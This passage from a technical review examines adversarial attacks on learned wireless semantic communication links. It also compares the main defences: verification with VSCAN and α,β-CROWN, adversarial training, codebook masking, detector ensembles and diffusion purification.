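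Such an improvement may be possible. The gradient attack on DeepJSCC uses no restarts and does not try to shrink the perturbation afterwards. It still needed much less power than the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack, which is surprising and suggests that this baseline was not working well.

The ratio also depends on the damage target. Because of the cliff effect, an attacker needs roughly the same power to reduce a conventional link's PSNR to 25 dB as to 15 dB. If a learned link's compression error is negligible and its output changes in proportion to the perturbation, reducing its PSNR to 25 dB takes only a tenth of the power needed to reach 15 dB, or 0.011, which is only about 1.5 times the conventional link's 0.0075. This estimate is rough, but it shows that a severe target favours the learned link.

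The figure of 0.0075 also depends on the choice of code. It is for a rate-5/6 code, in which only one transmitted bit in six is redundant. Engineers who expected an attack would probably add more redundancy and accept a less detailed picture.

In an earlier comparison, *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2019) found the opposite. They simulated links that send one of 16 messages in seven channel uses. At a PSR of −6 dB, a conventional link with a simple Hamming code made fewer errors than a learned one under both jamming and a calculated perturbation. But they had computed that perturbation on a neural network, and it did no more harm to the Hamming code than jamming did. Zhang and colleagues designed a separate attack for each kind of link, which makes their comparison fairer. The measures also differ, since Sadeghi and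 Larsson count wrong messages and Zhang and colleagues measure distortion.

### Distortion is not meaning

Zhang and colleagues do not include a classifier in their bound or their experiments, and Sagduyu and colleagues showed in their digit study that reconstruction error does not determine label error.

Changing the label can require far less distortion than reaching the 15 dB target. A change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 picture has a squared norm of 3, compared with 97 for the 15 dB target, and one classifier that Croce and Hein tested kept an accuracy of only 6.4% at that bound. If an attacker could make the decoder produce a change that fools the classifier as easily as a large overall error, changing the label would take about 1/32 of the power, or 0.0034, which is less than half the power that broke the conventional link. The decoder may not be able to produce the required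 change with so little power, and measuring this would take an attack on the label with the same equipment.

An LDPC decoder reports a failure when it cannot satisfy its parity equations, so the receiver can request the picture again, but a DeepJSCC decoder always produces a picture. An attacker who wants the monitoring centre to see "no intruder" gains far more from a believable wrong picture than from an error message.

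The bound also does not cover perturbations that enter before the encoder. A conventional link does not protect against them either, since it accurately transmits the altered image to the classifier.

A Lipschitz argument can cover labels if it includes the classifier. If the classifier has Lipschitz constant C, the gap between any two class scores changes by at most √2 · C · G · ‖δ‖. The label cannot change as long as this bound is less than the true class's lead over every other class. With C = 2, G = 1.5 and a lead of 3, no perturbation of norm below about 0.71 can change the label. Such a guarantee is usually very conservative because it assumes the worst-case amplification over all images applies to the given image.

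### How a verifier proves that a label cannot change

A neural network verifier gets tighter results by examining a single image and a single set of perturbations. It must prove that the true class scores higher than every other class under all of the infinitely many perturbations in the set.

Suppose the perturbation can set a value u anywhere between −1 and 1, and the true class's lead is

0.5 + max(0, u) − max(0, 0.9u)

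The lead never falls below 0.5, but the simplest verifiers track only the range of each term and ignore that both terms depend on the same u. The first maximum lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.9, so their lower bound on the lead is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and the proof fails.

A better method, α-CROWN, encloses each term between straight lines. For any slope α from 0 to 1, max(0, u) is at least αu, and max(0, 0.9u) is at most 0.45u + 0.45. The lead is therefore at least

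0.05 + (α − 0.45)u

With α = 0.45, u drops out and the lead is at least 0.05, which proves the label is safe. With α = 0 or α = 1, the proof would fail. The software adjusts the slopes by gradient steps, as an attacker adjusts a perturbation. Its successor, α,β-CROWN, can also split the problem into cases, such as u below 0 and u above 0, and prove each one separately.

A verifier's run ends with a proof, a perturbation that changes the label, or no answer within the time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. This weakens the proofs in practice, because results very close to a decision boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. Verifiers can also give wrong answers. The competition, which α,β-CROWN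 won, deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one.

### VSCAN

*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) applies these tools to a complete semantic link. Its framework, VSCAN, treats the encoder, decoder and task classifier as one network. It simultaneously allows for image blur, channel noise of up to three standard deviations per value, and adversarial noise from a generator like the one Bahramali and colleagues designed.

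VSCAN first calculates the smallest and largest amounts that the generator can add to each transmitted value, using a mixed-integer program in which a binary variable records whether each unit of the network is off or on. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) had used the same technique to verify image classifiers in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. The resulting ranges form a box that contains every perturbation the generator can produce and some that it cannot. A proof for the whole box therefore also holds for the generator. A harmful perturbation found inside the box may be a false alarm, so VSCAN checks whether any input to the generator would produce it.

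Le and colleagues tested small networks, with about 160,000 parameters in total, on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. They took ten pictures from each dataset, one per class, and combined each with ten ranges of the generator's input and three power limits, from −10 to −5 dB relative to the signal. (They call this ratio PNR, but it is closer to what other papers call PSR.) The combinations give 600 properties, each a claim that one picture keeps its label under one set of disturbances.

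VSCAN proved 263 of the 600 properties, or 44%. Attacks broke about 291, and roughly 46 remained undecided. PGD found as many failures as VSCAN did, but only VSCAN could prove that any properties held. Attacks broke 232 of the 300 properties for CIFAR-10 but only 59 of the 300 for FashionMNIST. At least 195 of the 263 proofs must therefore be for FashionMNIST.

The 44% figure comes from only 20 pictures, so it is not an accuracy under attack. The proofs also do not cover every perturbation within the power limit. They apply to one trained generator, and each range applies to all components of its random input at once. If the input has 16 components, the chance that a random draw puts them all in the same tenth of the allowed range is about 10⁻¹⁵. The boxes may contain noise from many other inputs, but the proofs do not establish how much of the generator's normal output the boxes cover.

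### Fewer dimensions and easier proofs

In further tests, Le and colleagues varied the number of values the encoder transmits. They conclude that compact representations are more secure and advise designers to use few dimensions. The table shows their results for 300 properties at each size, using the verifier that proved the most:

| Values transmitted | Proved | Broken by PGD | Undecided | Possible share of robust properties |
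|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 | 106 | 44 | 50–65% |
| 32 | 13 | 95 | 192 | 4–68% |
| 64 | 1 | 91 | 208 | 0.3–70% |

The last column is based on *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), which points out that in such tests the share of proved cases is a lower limit on true robustness and the share that survives PGD is an upper limit. The three ranges overlap almost completely, so the link with 64 values could be the least or the most robust of the three.

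As dimensions were added, the number of proofs fell sharply and the number of successful attacks fell slightly, from 106 to 91. This is weak evidence that more dimensions make the link harder to attack, because the properties share a few pictures and a stronger attack might break more of them. Using few dimensions makes the link easier to verify, which helps a designer who needs a proof, but these results do not suggest that it makes the link harder to attack.

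The later study of DeepJSCC decoders by the same group illustrates the difference. Le and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the mean absolute pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every received signal within a given range of noise and phase error. They first treated each symbol's phase error as independent, although one unknown rotation affects all symbols equally. Adding this constraint to the verifier tightened the proof, lowering the median limit for the largest decoder from 0.46 to 0.27, but did not make the decoder any harder to attack.

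Better proofs and the penalty on G worked best together. At a phase error of up to 10 degrees, Le and colleagues tried to prove robustness for 350 combinations of picture, SNR and error limit on the largest decoder. They proved none with ordinary noise training, 19 with the penalty on G, and 192 when they added the shared rotation. So robustness can sometimes be proved for a link with 256 complex symbols, far more than VSCAN could handle.

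### From the proof to the radio

Le and colleagues also tested their proved error limits with two small software-defined radios. They sent one picture from each CIFAR-10 class 30 times. The largest mean absolute error in the 300 transmissions was 0.082, below the largest proved limit of 0.128. The trial had no attacker, so it supports the channel model but not resistance to attack. In principle, the proof also covers deliberate interference, as long as the interference and noise together stay within the assumed range.

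A limit of 0.128 is also fairly loose. It allows an average error of about 33 steps on the usual 256-level pixel scale, which could easily change a label. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed range covers three standard deviations of noise for each value separately. With 512 real values per picture, all stay within that range in only about 25% of transmissions. The measured errors stayed below the limits anyway, probably because the proof allows for the worst combination of errors, which random noise rarely approaches.

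The guarantee holds only while the SNR and phase error stay within the range used in the proof. Zhang, Liang and colleagues suggest building into the link a table where the receiver can look up whether a certificate is valid under current conditions and what to do if it is not. Le and colleagues can recalculate a limit in well under a second, so a receiver could also update its certificate as conditions change. But the receiver estimates those conditions from known pilot symbols, and an attacker who disturbs the pilots could make it rely on a certificate that no longer applies.

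## Defences tested under attack

Few semantic links have a proof of robustness, so most evidence for a defence comes from attacking it. High accuracy under attack can mean that the defence works or that the attack was weak.

### Training on attacked examples

The most common defence is adversarial training. It adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the loss under the worst perturbation within the norm bound:

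minimise over θ: mean over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

For each batch of samples, adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD, holds the perturbations fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed samples. It then attacks the updated network with the next batch. With a 20-step attack, each update takes about 21 gradient computations instead of one, but the finished network runs as fast as one trained without attacks.

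Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Suppose a classifier can use either one strong input value or 100 faint ones. The strong value is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Each faint value has a mean of +0.2 or −0.2, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the faint values has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 0.4 can push that average to the other side of zero, making its sign right only 2.3% of the time, but cannot flip the strong value. Adversarial training therefore makes the classifier rely on the strong value, which lowers clean accuracy from 97.7% to 90% but keeps accuracy at 90% under attack.

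Dong, Wang and Yao (2021), in *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability*, found that ordinary adversarial training protected a learned link that sends one of 16 messages, but considerably raised its error rate when there was no attack. Training a generator together with the decoder gave similar protection and kept the error rate low without an attack. The generator learned to raise the decoder's loss on perturbed signals, while the decoder learned to lower its combined loss on clean and perturbed signals.

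The test was fairly weak because it used a single-step, input-agnostic attack. Dong and colleagues say ordinary adversarial training succeeded because it used the same perturbations as the test. An attack with more steps, recomputed against each hardened decoder, might have done more damage.

### SemMixed

SemMixed, the defence that Nan and colleagues designed for their MobileSC link, replaces the inner maximum with two trained generators, their own SemAdv and the Bahramali generator. Training starts from an already trained link. Half of the batches are clean, and a randomly chosen generator perturbs each of the others. SemAdv's target class varies between batches so that the training protects every class.

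At an SNR of 10 dB and a PSR of −4 dB, average accuracy under attack was close to 100% on MNIST, about the same as without an attack. On CIFAR-10 it was about 5% below the unattacked level. Training on only one of the generators did not effectively protect picture quality against the other. The extra training took about four hours on one graphics card, compared with three hours to train the original link.

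These accuracies may be too optimistic. The published algorithm updates only the link's weights, so the link is trained against two fixed generators. A determined attacker would train new generators against the hardened link, but Nan and colleagues do not describe doing this.

### Masking and codebooks

In *Robust Semantic Communications with Masked VQ-VAE Enabled Codebook*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) remove part of the perturbation before transmission. Their system divides an image into 196 patches and drops half, with a higher chance of dropping those where perturbations tend to do the most harm. An encoder turns each remaining patch into a feature vector. The system replaces this vector with the nearest of 256 vectors in a codebook that the transmitter and receiver share, and transmits only that vector's index.

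Replacing each feature with the nearest codebook entry can erase a small perturbation or magnify it. If the only entries are 0 and 1, a shift from 0.1 to 0.4 disappears because both values map to 0, but a shift from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the result from 0 to 1, ten times the original change. To make such jumps less likely, Hu and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pushes the codebook vectors apart. They also use a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's weights as well as the input image.

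Dropping patches removes information along with the perturbation. Keeping half of each image gave the best accuracy at an L∞ bound of 0.016, but keeping more than half worked better at 0.008.

On CIFAR-10, the full defended system kept an accuracy of 68.7% under a five-step white-box attack at the larger bound, about 4/255. Two comparison links, one using a Transformer and the other a ResNet, kept 9.5% and 8.2%. Perturbations transferred from those links reduced the defended system's accuracy to 82.3% and 85.3%. The white-box attack reduced accuracy more than the transferred ones, as expected, so its gradients were of some use.

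Five steps are still few, and the codebook lookup, like rounding, has no useful derivative. A longer attack with several restarts might find more errors. The low accuracy of the comparison links suggests that they had no adversarial training. If so, the codebook alone does not explain the gap of nearly 60 points.

The system sends 196 symbols per picture, compared with 53,760 for JPEG with an LDPC code. The comparison exaggerates the saving because it treats CIFAR-10 pictures as 224 × 224 pixels. With the same code and modulation, the original 32 × 32 pictures would each take only 12,288 symbols without compression.

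### Several classifiers and a detector

Because robust classifiers tend to be less accurate on clean signals, a receiver would ideally use them only during an attack. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ROME*, which appeared in a journal in 2026, propose a receiver with four classifiers. One has ordinary training, and the other three have adversarial training against increasingly powerful attacks. A detector network estimates whether an attack is present and which of three power ranges it falls in. The receiver then averages the classifiers' outputs:

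p = w₀p₀ + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Here pᵢ holds the class probabilities from classifier i, and the weight wᵢ depends on the detector's confidence in power level i. If the power is near the boundary between two levels, the detector splits the weight between them, so choosing the wrong level does little harm.

The test attack is an input-agnostic generator that can adjust to different power limits. At a PSR of −7 dB, it reduced an undefended classifier to 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing. Zhou and colleagues also trained an adaptive version of the generator against the whole defended receiver, rewarding it for causing wrong labels and wrong power estimates.

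Under the adaptive attack, the detector identified the right level 62.22% of the time on CIFAR-10 at an SNR of 7 dB, and 70.91% of the time on MNIST. Guessing among four levels would give 25%. The generator had learned to mislead all four classifiers equally, which brought their accuracies close together and left the receiver less to gain by shifting weight between them. Zhou and colleagues analyse the ensemble's robustness theoretically, but they assume that the detector is clearly correct in the middle of each power range, which an adaptive attacker tries to prevent.

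Even the adaptive generator does not use the message. A PGD attack that did use it damaged the undefended classifier more than the generator did, so an attacker with more information would probably do more harm to the ensemble too.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn noise into realistic data in many small steps. As a defence, it first adds noise to the attacked data u:

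u′ = √a · u + √(1 − a) · noise

The model then removes the noise step by step, ideally along with the perturbation. A smaller *a* means more noise, which erases more of the perturbation but also more of the detail that distinguishes one class from another. *Asymmetric Diffusion Based Channel-Adaptive Secure Wireless Semantic Communications* (2023) applies this method to transmitted images and uses reinforcement learning to adapt the diffusion to the channel.

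The added noise alone does not hide an adversarial perturbation. With a = 0.99 and pixels between 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1 relative to the picture, three times the largest change per pixel that a bound of 8/255 allows. But a perturbation within this bound can have an L2 norm of 1.74 on a CIFAR picture, and if it is aligned with the classifier's weights, it moves a linear score about 17 times as far as the noise typically does. The protection must therefore come from the denoising steps, which move the data toward the clean examples the model was trained on.

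Fallahreyhani and colleagues tested defences against a radio attack. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 19% for an undefended link, 33% with adversarial training and 40% with diffusion purification alone.

### TwinViT-DeepJSCC

In October 2026, Fallahreyhani and colleagues presented TwinViT-DeepJSCC, which combines several of these ideas in one link:

1. Two Transformer encoders process the same picture, and each produces half of the transmitted symbols. The total number of symbols is the same as for an ordinary link.
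2. A small network in each branch drops the values through which an attack could raise the loss most. It learns to recognise them from gradients during training and does not need gradients afterwards.
3. The receiver merges the two halves, giving more weight to the one that appears more reliable.
4. A severity estimator combines the SNR, the uncertainty in those weights and the disagreement between the halves.
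5. Diffusion purification starts from a higher noise level if the estimated severity is high or the SNR is low.

With r₁ and r₂ as the two received halves, the disagreement is

‖r₁ − r₂‖² / (‖r₁‖² + ‖r₂‖²)

The receiver compares it with the usual value for clean pictures at the same SNR, since noise alone also makes the halves differ.

Fallahreyhani and colleagues tested the link on CIFAR-100 at SNRs from −5 to 20 dB. They compared it with an undefended link, one with adversarial training on perturbed images, and one with diffusion purification only. All four links used the same number of symbols. The source-domain attacks were FGSM and 20-step PGD at 8/255, a Carlini–Wagner attack, and a query-based black-box attack.

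Across the SNRs tested, TwinViT-DeepJSCC was up to about 38 percentage points more accurate under PGD than the undefended link and up to 13 points more accurate than the best rival defence. It also had the highest accuracy under the other three attacks and under PGD at 2/255 and 4/255, with and without fading. Removing the masking, the adversarial training examples or the purification lowered accuracy under PGD.

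In the channel-domain test, the attacker transmitted a calculated waveform 10 dB below the sender's power. TwinViT-DeepJSCC again reconstructed pictures best, with a PSNR gain of up to 10.8 dB under fading, while adversarial training on perturbed pictures gave little protection. One likely reason is that a perturbed picture passes through the encoder and can only produce signals that the encoder can generate, whereas a radio perturbation is not limited to those signals. Hu and colleagues likewise found no obvious benefit from adversarial training against an input-agnostic perturbation at the receiver.

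Fallahreyhani and colleagues leave attacks on the individual modules to future work. The severity estimator would be a natural target. Both encoders receive the same altered picture, so an attacker could look for a perturbation that causes errors without making the two halves disagree:

maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ · severity(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The weight λ sets how much the attacker values a low severity estimate. If this attack succeeded, the receiver would purify the picture only lightly, and the gain of 38 points could shrink.

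### A controller that adapts to the threat

Purifying every picture wastes energy when there is no attack. In a companion study, also from October 2026, Fallahreyhani and colleagues trained a controller that sets the transmit power, the bandwidth and the number of denoising steps (0, 5, 10, 15 or 20) before each transmission. Its inputs include the channel quality, the classifier's confidence in the previous picture and an estimate of the attacker's current method. A recurrent network summarises earlier transmissions.

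The controller learns to minimise energy while keeping average loss and delay below set limits. It must also keep the average loss in the worst 10% of 64-transmission runs below a limit. This measure, called conditional value at risk, is meant to prevent a good overall average from hiding severe failures.

The table gives the results under the strongest radio attack, which used 20 gradient steps and transmitted at 5 dB below a reference power of 0.5 watts:

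| Defence | Accuracy | Modelled energy per picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 6 mJ |
| Adversarial training | 33% | 6 mJ |
| Diffusion only, 15 steps | 40% | 21 mJ |
| Controller | 52% | 18.9 mJ |

Under a 20-step PGD attack on the picture at 12/255, accuracy was 60% with the controller and 50% with diffusion only. Each result covers 6,400 transmissions per trained controller, so chance is unlikely to explain differences of 10 points or more. The risk measure was 0.38 under the picture attack, below the limit of 0.40, and 0.42 under the radio attack, slightly above it. Neither value is precise, because the measure depends on only the ten worst of the 100 runs in each test.

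It is unclear why the controller is so much more accurate. The diffusion-only link already uses full power and bandwidth, and the energy figures imply that the controller averaged only 13 or 14 denoising steps. Presumably it gains accuracy by varying the number of steps between pictures, but it has to choose that number before each picture arrives.

Fallahreyhani and colleagues used a stronger attack than most of these studies did. They computed it through the complete defence, accounted for the randomness of purification and included restarts. They also kept the strongest attack levels out of training, so the results cover somewhat larger perturbations than the controller had trained on.

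The attacker in these tests does not try to manipulate the controller's estimates over time. In training, an attack continued from one transmission to the next with probability 0.85, so it lasted nearly seven transmissions on average. An attacker who attacked only occasionally might often succeed before the controller had any sign of an attack.

### Comparing the costs and the tests

| Defence | Effect on clean accuracy | Extra computation | Protection beyond the training attacks | Adaptive attack |
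|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemMixed | small on MNIST | training only | weak if one generator is missing from training | no retrained generator described |
| Masked VQ-VAE | not separated from its other parts | a large Transformer at both ends | little from adversarial training at the receiver | white-box, but only five steps |
| ROME | small if the detector works | four classifiers and a detector | trained on PGD, tested on a generator | yes, but without the message |
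| TwinViT-DeepJSCC | rivals compared only under attack | two encoders and diffusion steps | tested in both domains | none on single modules |
| Controller | not reported | about 13 diffusion steps under strong attack | tested on stronger attacks than in training | yes, but not on its memory |

The extra computation can matter more on a radio link than in ordinary image classification. In the controller's cost model, 15 denoising steps take 18.75 milliseconds, while transmitting the picture's symbols takes at most 0.384 milliseconds. The controller also uses about three times as much energy as adversarial training, although these figures are modelled, not measured on hardware. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of AI defences that methods developed for standalone models rarely account for such limits.

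Adversarial training on perturbed images helps against perturbed images, and this gain has the best support. Fallahreyhani and colleagues found it under FGSM and PGD, which agrees with years of work on image classifiers. There is also fairly good evidence that this protection largely fails to carry over to radio perturbations, since two groups found this with different links and attacks. Diffusion purification probably adds real protection against radio attacks, because it beat adversarial training even when the attacker computed gradients through the purifier.

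The ranking of the more elaborate defences is much less certain. SemMixed's near-perfect accuracy on MNIST may have depended on the generators being left unchanged, and TwinViT-DeepJSCC's 13-point lead over its best rival may not hold under attacks on its individual modules.

The controller's 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 also needs checking, even though it was tested with a better attack. The hardened CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept only about 44% accuracy at 8/255, with a tenth as many classes, a smaller perturbation and no radio channel. Later defences have improved on that classifier, but tests of diffusion defences have often overstated their robustness. An independent test with more attack steps, and with gradients averaged over many runs of the purifier, would show how much of the 60% remains.
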